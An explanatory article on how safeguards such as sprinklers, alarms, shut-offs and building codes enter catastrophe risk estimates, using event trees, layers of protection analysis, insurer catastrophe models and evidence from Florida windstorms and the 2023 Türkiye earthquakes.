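# How safeguards enter estimates of catastrophe risk, and whether they make the estimates too high or too low

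## What a barrier is and which risk an estimate describes

Catastrophe risk is the chance that a source of harm causes very large losses within a given period. Analysts estimate it for earthquakes, fires, reactor accidents and pandemics, and more recently for advanced AI systems. In most of these fields, safeguards such as building codes, sprinklers, containment vessels or ambulance services help protect people from the harm. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how well these safeguards work, even if the analyst never states it, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate too high or too low.

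In an office block with sprinklers on every floor and a fire station a few streets away, fire is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard broadly, as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. If a faulty cable sets a desk alight, that is the *initiating event*, which starts a possible accident and makes the safeguards necessary. The *exposure* is the people and property the fire can reach, which might include four hundred staff at noon but only three cleaners at night. The sprinklers and the fire crew are *barriers* (or safeguards), measures that stop a hazard from causing harm or limit the harm.

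Two different numbers describe the danger to this block. *Gross risk* is the risk as it would be without the barriers, with no sprinklers overhead and no crew on the way. *Residual risk* is what remains with the barriers in place and working as well as they really do. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a short guidance note, compares the pair to water above and below a filter. ("Inherent" is a common synonym for "gross".)

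Exposure matters because risk depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, an entry in its official terminology, defines risk as the potential loss over a specific period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A fire at noon and a fire at midnight may be equally likely to destroy the block but kill very different numbers of people. The calculations below hold the block's contents constant and concern only the probability of one outcome, the loss of the whole block.

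### What counts as a barrier

Engineers had used the word "barrier" for decades when *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) surveyed its use in industries from nuclear power to offshore oil and found no common definition. The paper proposed that a barrier is any means, physical or not, "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents and other unwanted events. "Planned" means that reducing risk is at least one of the barrier's purposes, so a rainstorm that happens to put out a fire does not count. Here, prevention lowers the likelihood of a hazardous event, control limits its extent or duration so that it does not escalate, and mitigation reduces its effects.

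Sklet collected many classifications of barriers, and the one that divides them into physical, technical and administrative barriers is enough for most purposes. Physical barriers, such as concrete floors and fire walls, are part of the construction. Technical barriers, such as sprinklers, activate once the hazard materialises. Administrative barriers (or, slightly more broadly, institutional barriers) consist of rules, procedures and organisations, for example an evacuation drill or a ban on welding near paper stores. The fire service is also an institutional barrier, though it relies on a lot of equipment.

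Barriers also differ in whether they have to act. A passive barrier, such as a fire wall, works just by being there. An active barrier generally has to detect the event, decide what to do and then do it, and it can fail at any of these steps. A fire crew, for example, needs an alarm, a dispatcher who believes it and a clear road. A barrier's *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it does not do its job when it is needed.

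Sklet also separates barriers, which act directly on the course of an accident, from "risk influencing factors", which only change how well a barrier performs. His examples of such factors are the testing of gas detectors and the competence of an outside checker. By this definition, a yearly inspection of the sprinkler pump is not a barrier, and neither is much of a building code, since it works through the walls and sprinklers it requires owners to install. One can still call the code an institutional barrier, and it may be the reason the sprinklers exist. But an analyst who credits the code in full and then also credits the sprinklers has counted the same protection twice.

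It is similarly easy to confuse preventing an accident with protecting against it, because the distinction depends on the choice of initiating event. Sklet gives the example of an automatic shutdown that guards a process plant against excess pressure. The shutdown is preventive if the initiating event is a release of gas, but protective if it is the excess pressure itself. Sprinklers in the office block likewise protect against the effects of a desk fire but prevent a floor-wide fire. An analyst who starts from the number of desk fires should therefore list the sprinklers among the barriers, while one who starts from the number of floor-wide fires should leave them out, because they have already reduced that number.

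*Risk plus barriers = safety?* describes three routes to safety: eliminating hazards, preventing initiating events and protecting against outcomes. Barriers serve the last two. The article argues that they are necessary but basically reactive, so they cannot guarantee safety by themselves. When a hazard is eliminated, as in a building with no gas supply, there is no need for a gas detector or for an estimate of how often it fails.

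### Which risk the number describes

Official definitions of residual risk differ enough that the choice between them can change an estimate considerably. The glossary of HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004), the British government's handbook on risk management, defines residual risk as the exposure after an organisation has acted to manage a risk, "making the assumption that the action is effective". This is the risk when barriers work as intended, but an estimate of catastrophe ought to describe the risk that people actually run. If a caretaker has shut the valve that feeds a building's sprinklers, the actual risk to the occupants is higher than the intended one. The current edition, the UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, comes closer to describing actual risk. It warns that even carefully designed controls might not produce the intended outcome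 and can introduce new risks, and it lists the effectiveness of existing controls among the things an analysis should consider.

Estimates also differ in where the list of barriers ends. According to UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017), residual risk is the risk that remains even when effective risk-reduction measures are in place, and it is the reason societies must maintain emergency services. Under that definition, the fire crew exists to deal with the residual risk. If the crew counts as a barrier, as it does here, the residual risk is only what remains after the crew has responded, so the figure is smaller. Either convention works, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other is misleading.

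Gross risk is also ambiguous, because it is not obvious which barriers to remove. Sklet reports a distinction between inherent barriers, which engineers create by changing the design (a thicker vessel wall, a smaller stock of chemicals), and add-on barriers, which exist purely for safety, such as pressure valves and sprinklers. It is easy to imagine an office block without its sprinklers, but not without its floors and walls, because they are part of the building itself. An estimate of gross risk therefore means little unless the analyst lists the barriers it leaves out.

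HM Treasury gives two reasons for recording gross risk anyway. Without it, an organisation does not know its exposure if a control fails, and it cannot tell whether it is spending money to control a risk that was tolerable to begin with. The handbook gives the example of a traveller with an important meeting. Before any precaution, the likelihood and impact of missing the train are both high. Planning to catch an earlier train reduces the likelihood to low but leaves the impact unchanged.

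Gross risk is hard to observe directly. Most of the fires in a city's records broke out in buildings with some protection, so the records largely describe residual risk. *Inherently Confusing*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, cautions that judging inherent risk from historical occurrences is very difficult and can easily produce estimates that are too pessimistic or too optimistic. It advises gathering data on how often the initiating event occurs, before giving any credit for controls. For a crane, that means counting failures of the wire rope or the hoist brake.

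### Three layers and one product

The same reasoning applies to the largest catastrophes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses three defence layers to explain much of why some damaging processes could end humanity while the great majority could not. *Prevention* makes a catastrophe less likely to occur, for example by deflecting an asteroid. *Response* makes a catastrophe less likely to become global, as when health services contain an epidemic early. *Resilience* makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, and it depends on factors such as how widely people are spread over the planet and how much food some of them have stored. Engineers use the term *defence in depth* for a series of barriers that must all fail before harm occurs.

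For a given risk, the probability of extinction is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it goes on to cause a global catastrophe given that it got past prevention, and e is the probability that it kills everyone, or rules out recovery, given that it got past both. The conditions ("given that") are essential. Response only comes into play for events that prevention failed to stop, and those events are not a fair sample of all events. A pathogen that slips past a good surveillance system is more likely than most to be one that spreads before anyone falls ill. Its chance of going global is higher than the average for all pathogens, and the higher figure is the one that belongs in the product.

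Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. The effect of an absolute change in one factor depends on the other two. For example, lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e. A layer may also provide little protection against some risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that if a large asteroid hits the Earth and causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will very likely be global. In that case g is close to 1, so almost all the protection has to come from prevention and resilience.

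They note that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, traffic restrictions imposed in response to a pandemic might slow research on a treatment that would have strengthened resilience. Outside events can also weaken a layer. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and congestion kept aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several barriers together. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities without accounting for this can give a badly wrong estimate.

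The general formula, for an office block or for a civilisation, has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(initiating event) × P(every barrier fails | initiating event)

The vertical bar means "given". With two barriers, the second factor is the probability that the sprinklers fail in a fire, times the probability that the crew fails in a fire that the sprinklers did not stop. Event trees and layers of protection analysis are two standard procedures for estimating these factors. The formula does not require the barriers to be independent. Analysts assume independence, often without noticing, when they replace a conditional probability with a barrier's average failure rate.

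Barriers that act before the initiating event, such as wiring inspections, lower the first factor, not the second. Setting the second factor to 1 therefore gives a gross risk that leaves out only the effect of barriers that act after the event.

### Four claims that can all be true

Suppose a city has 5,000 office blocks like the one above, and serious fires break out in 50 of them in one year. Sprinklers stop 45 of these fires. The crew puts out four of the remaining five, and one block burns down. The residual risk is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 5,000 per block per year.

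Barriers lower the true risk to buildings, whether or not anyone estimates it. If every serious fire would destroy its block without sprinklers or a fire crew, the gross risk is 1 in 100, fifty times the residual risk.

**Leaving barriers out makes an estimate too high.** If an analyst gives 1 in 100 as the risk to a block with its barriers in place, the estimate is fifty times too high. Counting the sprinklers but not the crew gives 1 in 1,000, which is still five times too high. The 1 in 100 figure would have been correct as an estimate of gross risk.

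**Crediting barriers too generously makes an estimate too low.** The city had 50 serious fires and lost one block. Sprinklers stopped 45 of the fires, so the crew faced only five and failed to stop one, a failure rate of 1/5. An analyst who divides that one failure by all 50 fires gets 1/50, which credits the crew with fires the sprinklers stopped. Multiplying 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/50 then gives 1 in 50,000, which is ten times too low, even though none of the figures is made up.

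**An estimate is also too low when it applies the record of a protected hazard to an unprotected one.** A block outside the city has the same wiring but no sprinklers and no fire station within reach. Its actual risk is 1 in 100. An estimate based on the city's record would be 1 in 5,000, which is fifty times too low even though the record is accurate.

Both errors are a factor of fifty, in opposite directions, because both grow as the barriers work better. An estimate for a protected building is too high if it leaves the barriers out, and an estimate for an unprotected building is too low if it uses the protected building's record. Knowing that sprinklers and fire crews work well is therefore not enough to tell which way a particular estimate is wrong. One also has to know which building the estimate is for and where its data came from.

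Whether an estimate omits a barrier can depend on where its data came from. An analyst might never mention sprinklers and multiply the rate of serious fires, 1 in 100, by the city's overall share of fires that end in the loss of a block, 1 in 50. The result, 1 in 5,000, is correct because that share already reflects the effect of sprinklers. A critic who noticed that sprinklers were missing and cut the estimate by a factor of ten to account for them would make it ten times too low.

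## How analysts put barriers into a probability

Engineers usually use an event tree or layers of protection analysis, a simpler method with strict rules about which barriers may count, to estimate the chance that every barrier fails. Insurers use catastrophe models, which rarely give a barrier such as a building code its own failure rate.

### Event trees

One example is a tank that receives petrol from a pipeline. A control system stops the flow when the tank is full, but about once in ten years it fails and the petrol keeps flowing. Three barriers can still prevent an overflow. An operator fails to respond to a separate high-level alarm 10% of the time, a float switch fails to stop the pump 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve fails 1% of the time.

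An event tree starts with the initiating event on the left of the page and splits at each barrier, in the order the barriers act, into one branch for success and one for failure. Each branch has a probability, and the frequency of any outcome is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by all the probabilities on the path to that outcome.

| What happens after the control system fails | Frequency per year | About once in |
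|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the flow | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 11 years |
| Operator fails, float switch works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 110 years |
| Operator and float switch fail, shut-off works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 1,000 years |
| All three fail and the tank overflows | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

The four frequencies add up to 0.1 because every failure of the control system leads to one of the four outcomes. If each tank overflows once in 100,000 years on average, an industry with 1,000 such tanks should expect one overflow a century.

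As with the fire crew in the office block, the percentage on each branch is how often the barrier fails in cases that the earlier barriers didn't stop, not how often it fails overall.

The tree also predicts how often near misses should occur, which a company can check against its records. A company with 100 tanks should need its float switches about once a year. If it needs them five times a year, either the control systems or the operators are worse than the analyst assumed. The shut-off is much harder to check because those 100 tanks would need it only about once a decade, and a hundred demands would take about a thousand years. Evidence for its 1% failure probability therefore has to come from deliberate tests.

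When a barrier has many parts, engineers often estimate its failure rate with a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, while an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. Nuclear engineers use an event tree for the sequence of an accident, combined with fault trees for the individual branches.

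Most computer programs for these combined models approximate the accident's probability. They list the minimal cutsets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures sufficient for the accident, and roughly add up their probabilities. Suppose a float switch fails if its contact sticks or its wiring breaks. If each fault has a probability of 1%, the sum is 2% and the exact answer is 1.99%. If each has a probability of 30%, the sum is 60% but the exact answer is 51%, because the sum counts cases with both faults twice. The approximation is therefore least accurate for unreliable barriers. *Can We Trust PSA?* (probabilistic safety assessment) compared it with exact calculation on a nuclear model and found that it gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

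### One barrier missing, one barrier overrated

The tank makes it easy to see how much a mistake about one barrier matters.

| Assumption about the barriers | Calculation | One overflow in | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at their true failure rates | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 100,000 years | None |
| Float switch left out | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years | 10 times too high |
| Shut-off left out | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1,000 years | 100 times too high |
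| Float switch credited with failing 1% of the time | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1,000,000 years | 10 times too low |

Leaving out a barrier raises the estimate most when that barrier is the best one. The largest error an omission can cause comes from forgetting all three barriers, which would give an estimate of one overflow in ten years, 10,000 times too high.

Overrating a barrier has no such limit, since an analyst can write 0.0001 where the true failure probability is 0.1. Omitting one barrier and overrating another can also cancel out. An analyst who forgets the float switch but assumes the operator fails only 1% of the time gets one overflow in 100,000 years, which is correct. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the individual figures are right.

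### Layers of protection analysis

The chemical industry developed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s. In its basic form, LOPA calculates only the last row of the event tree, where everything fails. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives a detailed guide to the method. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked on the report with industry and trade unions after a 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where about 300 tonnes of petrol had overflowed from a tank.

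The calculation is

f = Σ (initiating frequency × enabling conditions × barrier failures × conditional modifiers)

where f is the frequency of the harm and Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for every initiating event that could lead to it. "Barrier failures" is the product of the barriers' probabilities of failure on demand. An enabling condition is something that must be true when the initiating event occurs. For example, a delivery can only overfill a tank if it is larger than the space left inside. Conditional modifiers cover circumstances such as whether the vapour ignites and whether anyone is nearby.

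Enabling conditions and conditional modifiers lower the estimate as barriers do, even if nobody maintains them. HSE advises caution about taking much credit for enabling conditions, because a site can, for example, start accepting larger deliveries without anyone realising that the analysis no longer applies.

HSE allows an analyst to count a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective barrier must be able to prevent the harm without help from another barrier, so an active barrier must cover every step from detection to action. A level sensor with an alarm, for example, counts as a barrier only when combined with an operator who responds and a valve or pump that stops the flow.

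This rule can change an estimate considerably. Suppose the alarm fails to sound 10% of the time, and the operator fails to respond to a working alarm 10% of the time. The alarm and the operator are parts of one barrier, which fails if either part does, so its failure rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An analyst who treats them as two barriers multiplies the two failure rates and gets 1%.

A barrier's effectiveness also depends on the harm in question. A bund is a wall built around a tank to contain spills. It can protect the surrounding soil and water, but it cannot stop spilled petrol from forming a cloud of vapour. It therefore belongs in an estimate of pollution risk but not of explosion risk.

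A barrier is *independent* if it shares no component with the initiating event or with another barrier on the list. If a faulty gauge caused the overfilling, the analyst cannot count an alarm that relies on the same gauge. If an operator forgot to stop the delivery, the analyst may be wrong to count the same operator's response to an alarm a few minutes later. HSE permits a more detailed analysis that requires only "sufficient" independence, but the analyst must then examine how each part can fail.

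*Auditable* means that people can keep checking that the barrier still works. For a sensor, this involves inspections and functional tests. For an operator, HSE suggests emergency exercises and a review of training records.

HSE also limits the credit for some barriers. Analysts may assume that an operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. The same limit applies to automatic protection that does not comply with BS EN 61511, the standard for safety instruments in the process industries. Analysts also may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if its record looks better. That rate is close to the initiating frequency in the tank example.

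These limits will make some estimates too high, because some barriers perform better than the rules allow an analyst to claim, but they also offer some protection against overconfidence. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

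Analysts can disagree even when there are rules. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined studies from fuel storage sites after Buncefield. The problems included data quality and inconsistent treatment of dependence between initiating events and barriers. The 2009 guide took account of these findings.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often use LOPA to decide how reliable a new barrier must be. They express the answer as a *safety integrity level* (SIL), a grade for automatic safety functions such as the tank's shut-off. A level 1 function has a probability of failure on demand between 1% and 10%. The range for level 2 is 0.1% to 1%, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4.

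Suppose the tank has its operator and float switch but no shut-off yet, and the company's target is no more than one overflow in 100,000 years. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 overflows a year, or one in 1,000 years. That is a hundred times the target rate, so the new shut-off may fail at most 1% of the time, which is the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

The engineers leave the shut-off out of the calculation because they are trying to determine how reliable it needs to be, and including it would require them to assume a failure rate first. Leaving it out also shows whether the other barriers already meet the target, in which case the shut-off is unnecessary. HSE says the normal convention is to consider such a system only after all the other barriers.

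The figure of one overflow in 1,000 years is a gross risk only with respect to the shut-off. It includes the effects of the operator and the float switch but not the shut-off, so it is not the overflow risk of the finished plant.

Overrating a barrier at this stage affects the plant's design as well as the estimate. If the engineers believe that the float switch fails only 1% of the time, they will calculate one overflow in 10,000 years without the shut-off and conclude that a shut-off that fails 10% of the time is good enough. The tank meets its target in their calculation, but the actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one overflow in 10,000 years.

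### Catastrophe models

Event trees suit barriers that either work or fail. A well-built house does not fit this pattern, because it may crack in an earthquake and still protect the people inside. Insurers estimate losses from earthquakes, storms and floods with catastrophe models, which treat damage as a matter of degree.

A model of this kind starts with the hazard, a large catalogue of simulated events. Each event has a yearly frequency and an intensity at every location, such as the strength of shaking or the depth of water. The exposure is the insurer's list of properties, with the location, value, construction type and year built of each. For each type of building, a *vulnerability curve* gives the expected damage at each intensity, as a share of the cost of replacing the building.

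For each simulated event, the model finds the intensity at each property, uses the curve to estimate the damage, multiplies that by the property's value and adds up the losses. It then applies the terms of the insurance, such as deductibles. The result is a list of losses and their frequencies, from which the insurer can calculate the average loss per year and the probability that losses in a year will exceed a given amount.

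Analysts account for building standards in the vulnerability curve. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, each worth $200,000, and a strong earthquake occurs there once in 100 years on average. If the houses predate the seismic code, the curve might give 40% damage, for a total loss of $80 million. If they comply with the code, it might give 10%, or $20 million. Compliance would then reduce the average yearly loss from this earthquake from $800,000 to $200,000.

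The effect on the probability of a catastrophe depends on where the insurer draws the line. If a catastrophe means a loss above $50 million, the older houses face a 1% chance of one each year. For the newer houses, this earthquake no longer counts as a catastrophe at all. At a threshold of $10 million, the code would make no difference to the probability, although it would still prevent three quarters of the damage. (Real models also allow for variation around the curve, so the change would be less abrupt.)

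Insurers rarely know how carefully a particular house was built, so they often use its year of construction as a proxy for the building code it followed. A model overestimates the loss if it applies the damage curve for old houses to new ones, and the curve for new houses underestimates the loss if builders ignored the code. Modellers can also count the code twice, because they fit the curves partly to losses in past disasters, which may already reflect it.

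### How the breakdown changes the number

Event trees, LOPAs and catastrophe models all omit whatever the analyst did not think of. Most analysts know this and set aside some probability for other causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people set aside enough.

College students each saw one of three versions of a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The two shorter versions each left out three of the six main branches. The instructions warned that the listed categories probably did not cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused.

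People mostly did not move the share of the removed branches to "all other problems", as they would have if they had noticed what was missing. The figures below come from Slovic and colleagues, who also describe a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics. The correct share in the last column is what people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" combined.

| Participants who saw a shorter tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shorter tree | Correct share |
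|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Suppose an engineer estimating risk knows exactly how often the battery, fuel system and engine cause failures. Students who saw the full tree judged that these three account for about 53 of every 100 failures. If the engineer assumes that everything else makes up 14% of the total, as the students with the shorter tree did, the estimate comes to about 62 failures instead of 100, which is more than a third too low even though every listed figure is right.

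The answers in that experiment had to add up to 100, so it could not directly test whether a shorter tree changes the perceived total. In a second study that did, people who saw a shorter tree judged the overall chance that a car would fail to start to be lower.

With the same branches missing, the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", whereas the students moved only 16%. These figures suggest a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues convey when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

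People might underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree because those causes do not come to mind. They might also be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and count some of the missing ones under the branches they can see. Or they might trust the tree, and assume that whoever drew it included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested all three explanations. It found that failing to think of causes was a general problem and that ambiguous categories made it worse, but that the tree's credibility explained none of the effect. This suggests that warning people the list may be incomplete will not help much, since the warning does not supply the missing causes.

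According to HSE, before the Buncefield explosion analysts would have assumed that an overflowing petrol tank was most likely to cause a flash fire or a pool of burning fuel. They might well have put the worst outcome at a single death on the site. They had not recognised how much vapour a falling cascade of petrol produces. An event tree that ended in a small fire would have underestimated the risk even if the failure rate for every barrier had been correct.

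Breaking a risk into more parts can also raise the estimate even when nothing was missing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the car tree more important when it appeared as two branches. Adding detail within the branches had little effect.

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of such results. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

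P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for each description. A more detailed description generally brings more evidence to mind. People therefore give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

People might also take a detailed list as a hint that its items are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was plainly arbitrary, so people had no reason to take it as a hint. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

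By the same formula, an estimate for the petrol tank could depend on what the analyst lists. If "the tank overflows" has a support of 1 and "the tank does not overflow" has a support of 9, the judged probability of an overflow is 10%. If the analyst lists three ways for the tank to overflow, each with a support of 0.6, the support for an overflow rises to 1.8 and the probability to about 17%. If the analyst instead lists the ways the barriers could prevent an overflow, and this raises the support for "the tank does not overflow" from 9 to 15, the probability falls to about 6%. Two people with the same knowledge of the tank could therefore differ by a factor of almost three because one listed failures and the other listed barriers. The same effect can occur in estimates that divide an AI catastrophe into stages, wherever the probabilities come from judgement.

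Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many tanks in 1,000 would overflow. But this only partly remedies missing branches, because the students who overlooked nearly half the causes of car trouble were already estimating frequencies per 100 delays.

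## Building codes and the difference enforcement makes

When an insurer uses a house's year of construction as a proxy for its building code, it assumes that the builder followed the code. The *nominal barrier* is the protection a code would give if everyone followed it, and the *effective barrier* is the protection the actual building gives. Residual risk depends only on the effective barrier, but the nominal barrier is much easier to look up, because the code for any given year is public, while concrete hides the steel inside a column.

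A risk estimate that assumes buildings are as strong as the code requires is usually too low. It can also be too high, because some builders exceed the minimum and many structures are stronger than their designers calculated.

### Florida

Loss records are one way to measure how well a barrier works in practice. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) studies windstorm losses in Florida, where one code covers the whole state but local authorities enforce it. It measures local differences with the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule, which rates both the strength of the code a community has adopted and how well the community enforces it.

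The statewide code reduced losses by about 72%. Thorough local administration and enforcement reduced them by roughly another 15–25%. If the second reduction applies to the losses remaining after the first, a storm that would have caused $100 million in losses without the code causes about $28 million with it, and about $21–24 million where enforcement is thorough.

The 72% comes from real houses, so it already includes the effect of whatever enforcement Florida had on average. The 15–25% is the difference between better and worse enforcement within one American state, so it is weak evidence about a place where nobody inspects anything. The two figures therefore don't show that the text of a code matters much more than its enforcement. An analyst who applied the 72% to a place without inspections would be assuming that its code was enforced as well as Florida's.

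Other differences between houses could distort both figures. The code applies to new construction, so houses that follow it are also younger and have less worn roofs. If newer houses also tend to be further inland, some of the code's apparent benefit comes from weaker wind. Insured losses also leave out damage below the deductible. Towns that can afford good inspectors may also attract better builders, in which case some of the apparent benefit of enforcement comes from the builders. A study can adjust for the differences it has data on, but the quality of a builder is hard to record.

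### Türkiye and the missing denominator

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes with magnitudes of about 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Türkiye nine hours apart. According to official figures in *Failure of a Code-Compliant Reinforced Concrete Building* (2026), 53,537 people died and 39,441 buildings collapsed. Türkiye had adopted a much stricter seismic code in 1998, which took effect in practice around 2000. It required concrete buildings to be *ductile*, meaning able to bend and crack in an earthquake without collapsing.

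*Performance of RC buildings after Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes* (Binici, Yakut and colleagues, 2023) reports on surveys of reinforced concrete (RC) buildings in five provinces. About 97% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 2000. *After the earthquakes* (Turner, 2024) gives the same figure for the province of Kahramanmaraş alone, possibly because the earthquakes and the province share a name. The news site Hispanatolia applies the figure to more than 160,000 buildings that collapsed or were too damaged to keep, across 11 provinces.

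The figure seems to show that the new code worked very well. But it is the share of collapsed buildings that were old, and a risk estimate needs the share of old buildings that collapsed. If 97% of all the buildings in the region had been old, old and new ones would have collapsed equally often, and the 97% would be no evidence for the code at all. The number of times more likely an old building was to collapse is

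(0.97 / share of buildings that were old) ÷ (0.03 / share that were new)

so the answer depends heavily on how many new buildings there were.

| Assumed share of new buildings | Where the share comes from | Old buildings' collapse rate relative to new |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Hypothetical | Equal |
| 11% | Census and permit records, ten provinces | 4 times as high |
| 52% | Share of homes in the affected provinces | 35 times as high |
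| 58% | Share used for concrete buildings in Kahramanmaraş | 45 times as high |

*Revealing risk preferences* (2024) gives the 52% figure, and *Evaluating the Seismic Fragility and Code Compliance of Turkish Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (2025) gives the 58%. The 11% is calculated from two official counts. The 2000 census found 1,117,273 buildings in the ten worst-affected provinces, and another 144,269 received occupancy permits there between 2001 and 2021.

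The 97% is a share of buildings, so the denominator should also count buildings, which is a reason to prefer the 11%. New apartment blocks contain many more homes than old village houses, so new buildings make up a much larger share of homes than of buildings. The 58% is probably a share of households too. If it were a share of buildings, Kahramanmaraş would have more than 122,000 new concrete buildings, but all ten provinces together issued permits for only about 144,000 buildings of any kind. The national survey of building ages in the TMMOB Chamber of Architects' *6 February 2023 Earthquakes Detection and Evaluation Report* also counts households.

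With the two official counts, it is possible to make a rough estimate of the failure probabilities.

| What counts as failure | Number of buildings | Old buildings that failed | New buildings that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 39,441 | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Collapse, or damage that requires demolition | 160,000 | 13.9% | 3.3% |

Both rows assume that 97% of the failures were old buildings. The totals cover one more province than the building counts do. The permit records miss buildings built without a permit, and the census includes old buildings since demolished. Both errors make new buildings look worse relative to old ones than they were, so a ratio of four is probably too low, though 45 is almost certainly too high.

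Counts of failed new buildings vary, as the two rows of the table do, depending on which damaged buildings they include. Biswas (2023), in *A brief overview of Türkiye Earthquake*, relays a preliminary finding that more than 1,000 buildings from after 2000 collapsed or suffered significant damage. Binici and colleagues later put the number that collapsed or needed urgent demolition at over 5,000, about 3.5% of the new buildings with permits. Özer Akkuş, general secretary of the Chamber of Civil Engineers, objected to a government statistic on the age of the collapsed buildings partly because it left out heavily damaged ones, according to Turkish Minute. Including them roughly quadruples the failure probability of a new building but hardly changes the comparison between old and new buildings.

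A count of collapsed buildings also leaves out how many people were inside them. Permits for new buildings cover almost seven homes each on average, while older buildings had fewer than two. If the collapsed buildings were of average size for their age, the 3% that were new contained about 11% of the homes lost. Vuran, Serhatoğlu and colleagues (2024), in *Damage observations of RC buildings from 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake sequence*, point out that the newer buildings were larger and taller, so their collapse killed many people.

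Even with a perfect denominator, the difference between old and new buildings would reflect more than the code. Ready-mixed concrete and ribbed steel bars, which grip concrete better than smooth ones, became widespread after a 1999 earthquake that killed more than 17,000 people. Builders might have adopted them without the code. Old buildings have also had more time to corrode, and their owners have had more time to alter them.

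### Poor compliance or extreme shaking

A building can collapse because it was weaker than the code required or because the ground shook harder than the code allowed for. Under the Turkish code, an ordinary building should not collapse even in shaking so strong that it occurs there only once in 2,475 years on average, or about a 2% chance in any 50 years. Engineers design the building for weaker shaking, which occurs once in 475 years on average, and expect that shaking to cause some damage.

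Vuran and colleagues compared these levels with recordings from the two earthquakes. The rapid shaking that mostly affects low buildings exceeded the 2,475-year level at only a few stations, mainly in Antakya, while the slower shaking that affects taller buildings exceeded it at several stations along the fault. *Structural damages during the February 06, 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes in Turkey* concludes that some new buildings experienced larger forces than the code provided for, but that most new buildings designed and built to be ductile survived, often with heavy damage.

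The distinction matters because the two kinds of collapse affect different parts of an estimate. If a building falls in shaking below the code's limit, the safeguard failed when it was needed. If the shaking exceeded the limit, the building was not required to withstand it, and the error may lie in the estimate of how often such shaking occurs. An analyst who attributes every collapse to bad construction will underrate well-built houses, while one who attributes every collapse to an exceptional earthquake will expect badly built houses to survive an ordinary one.

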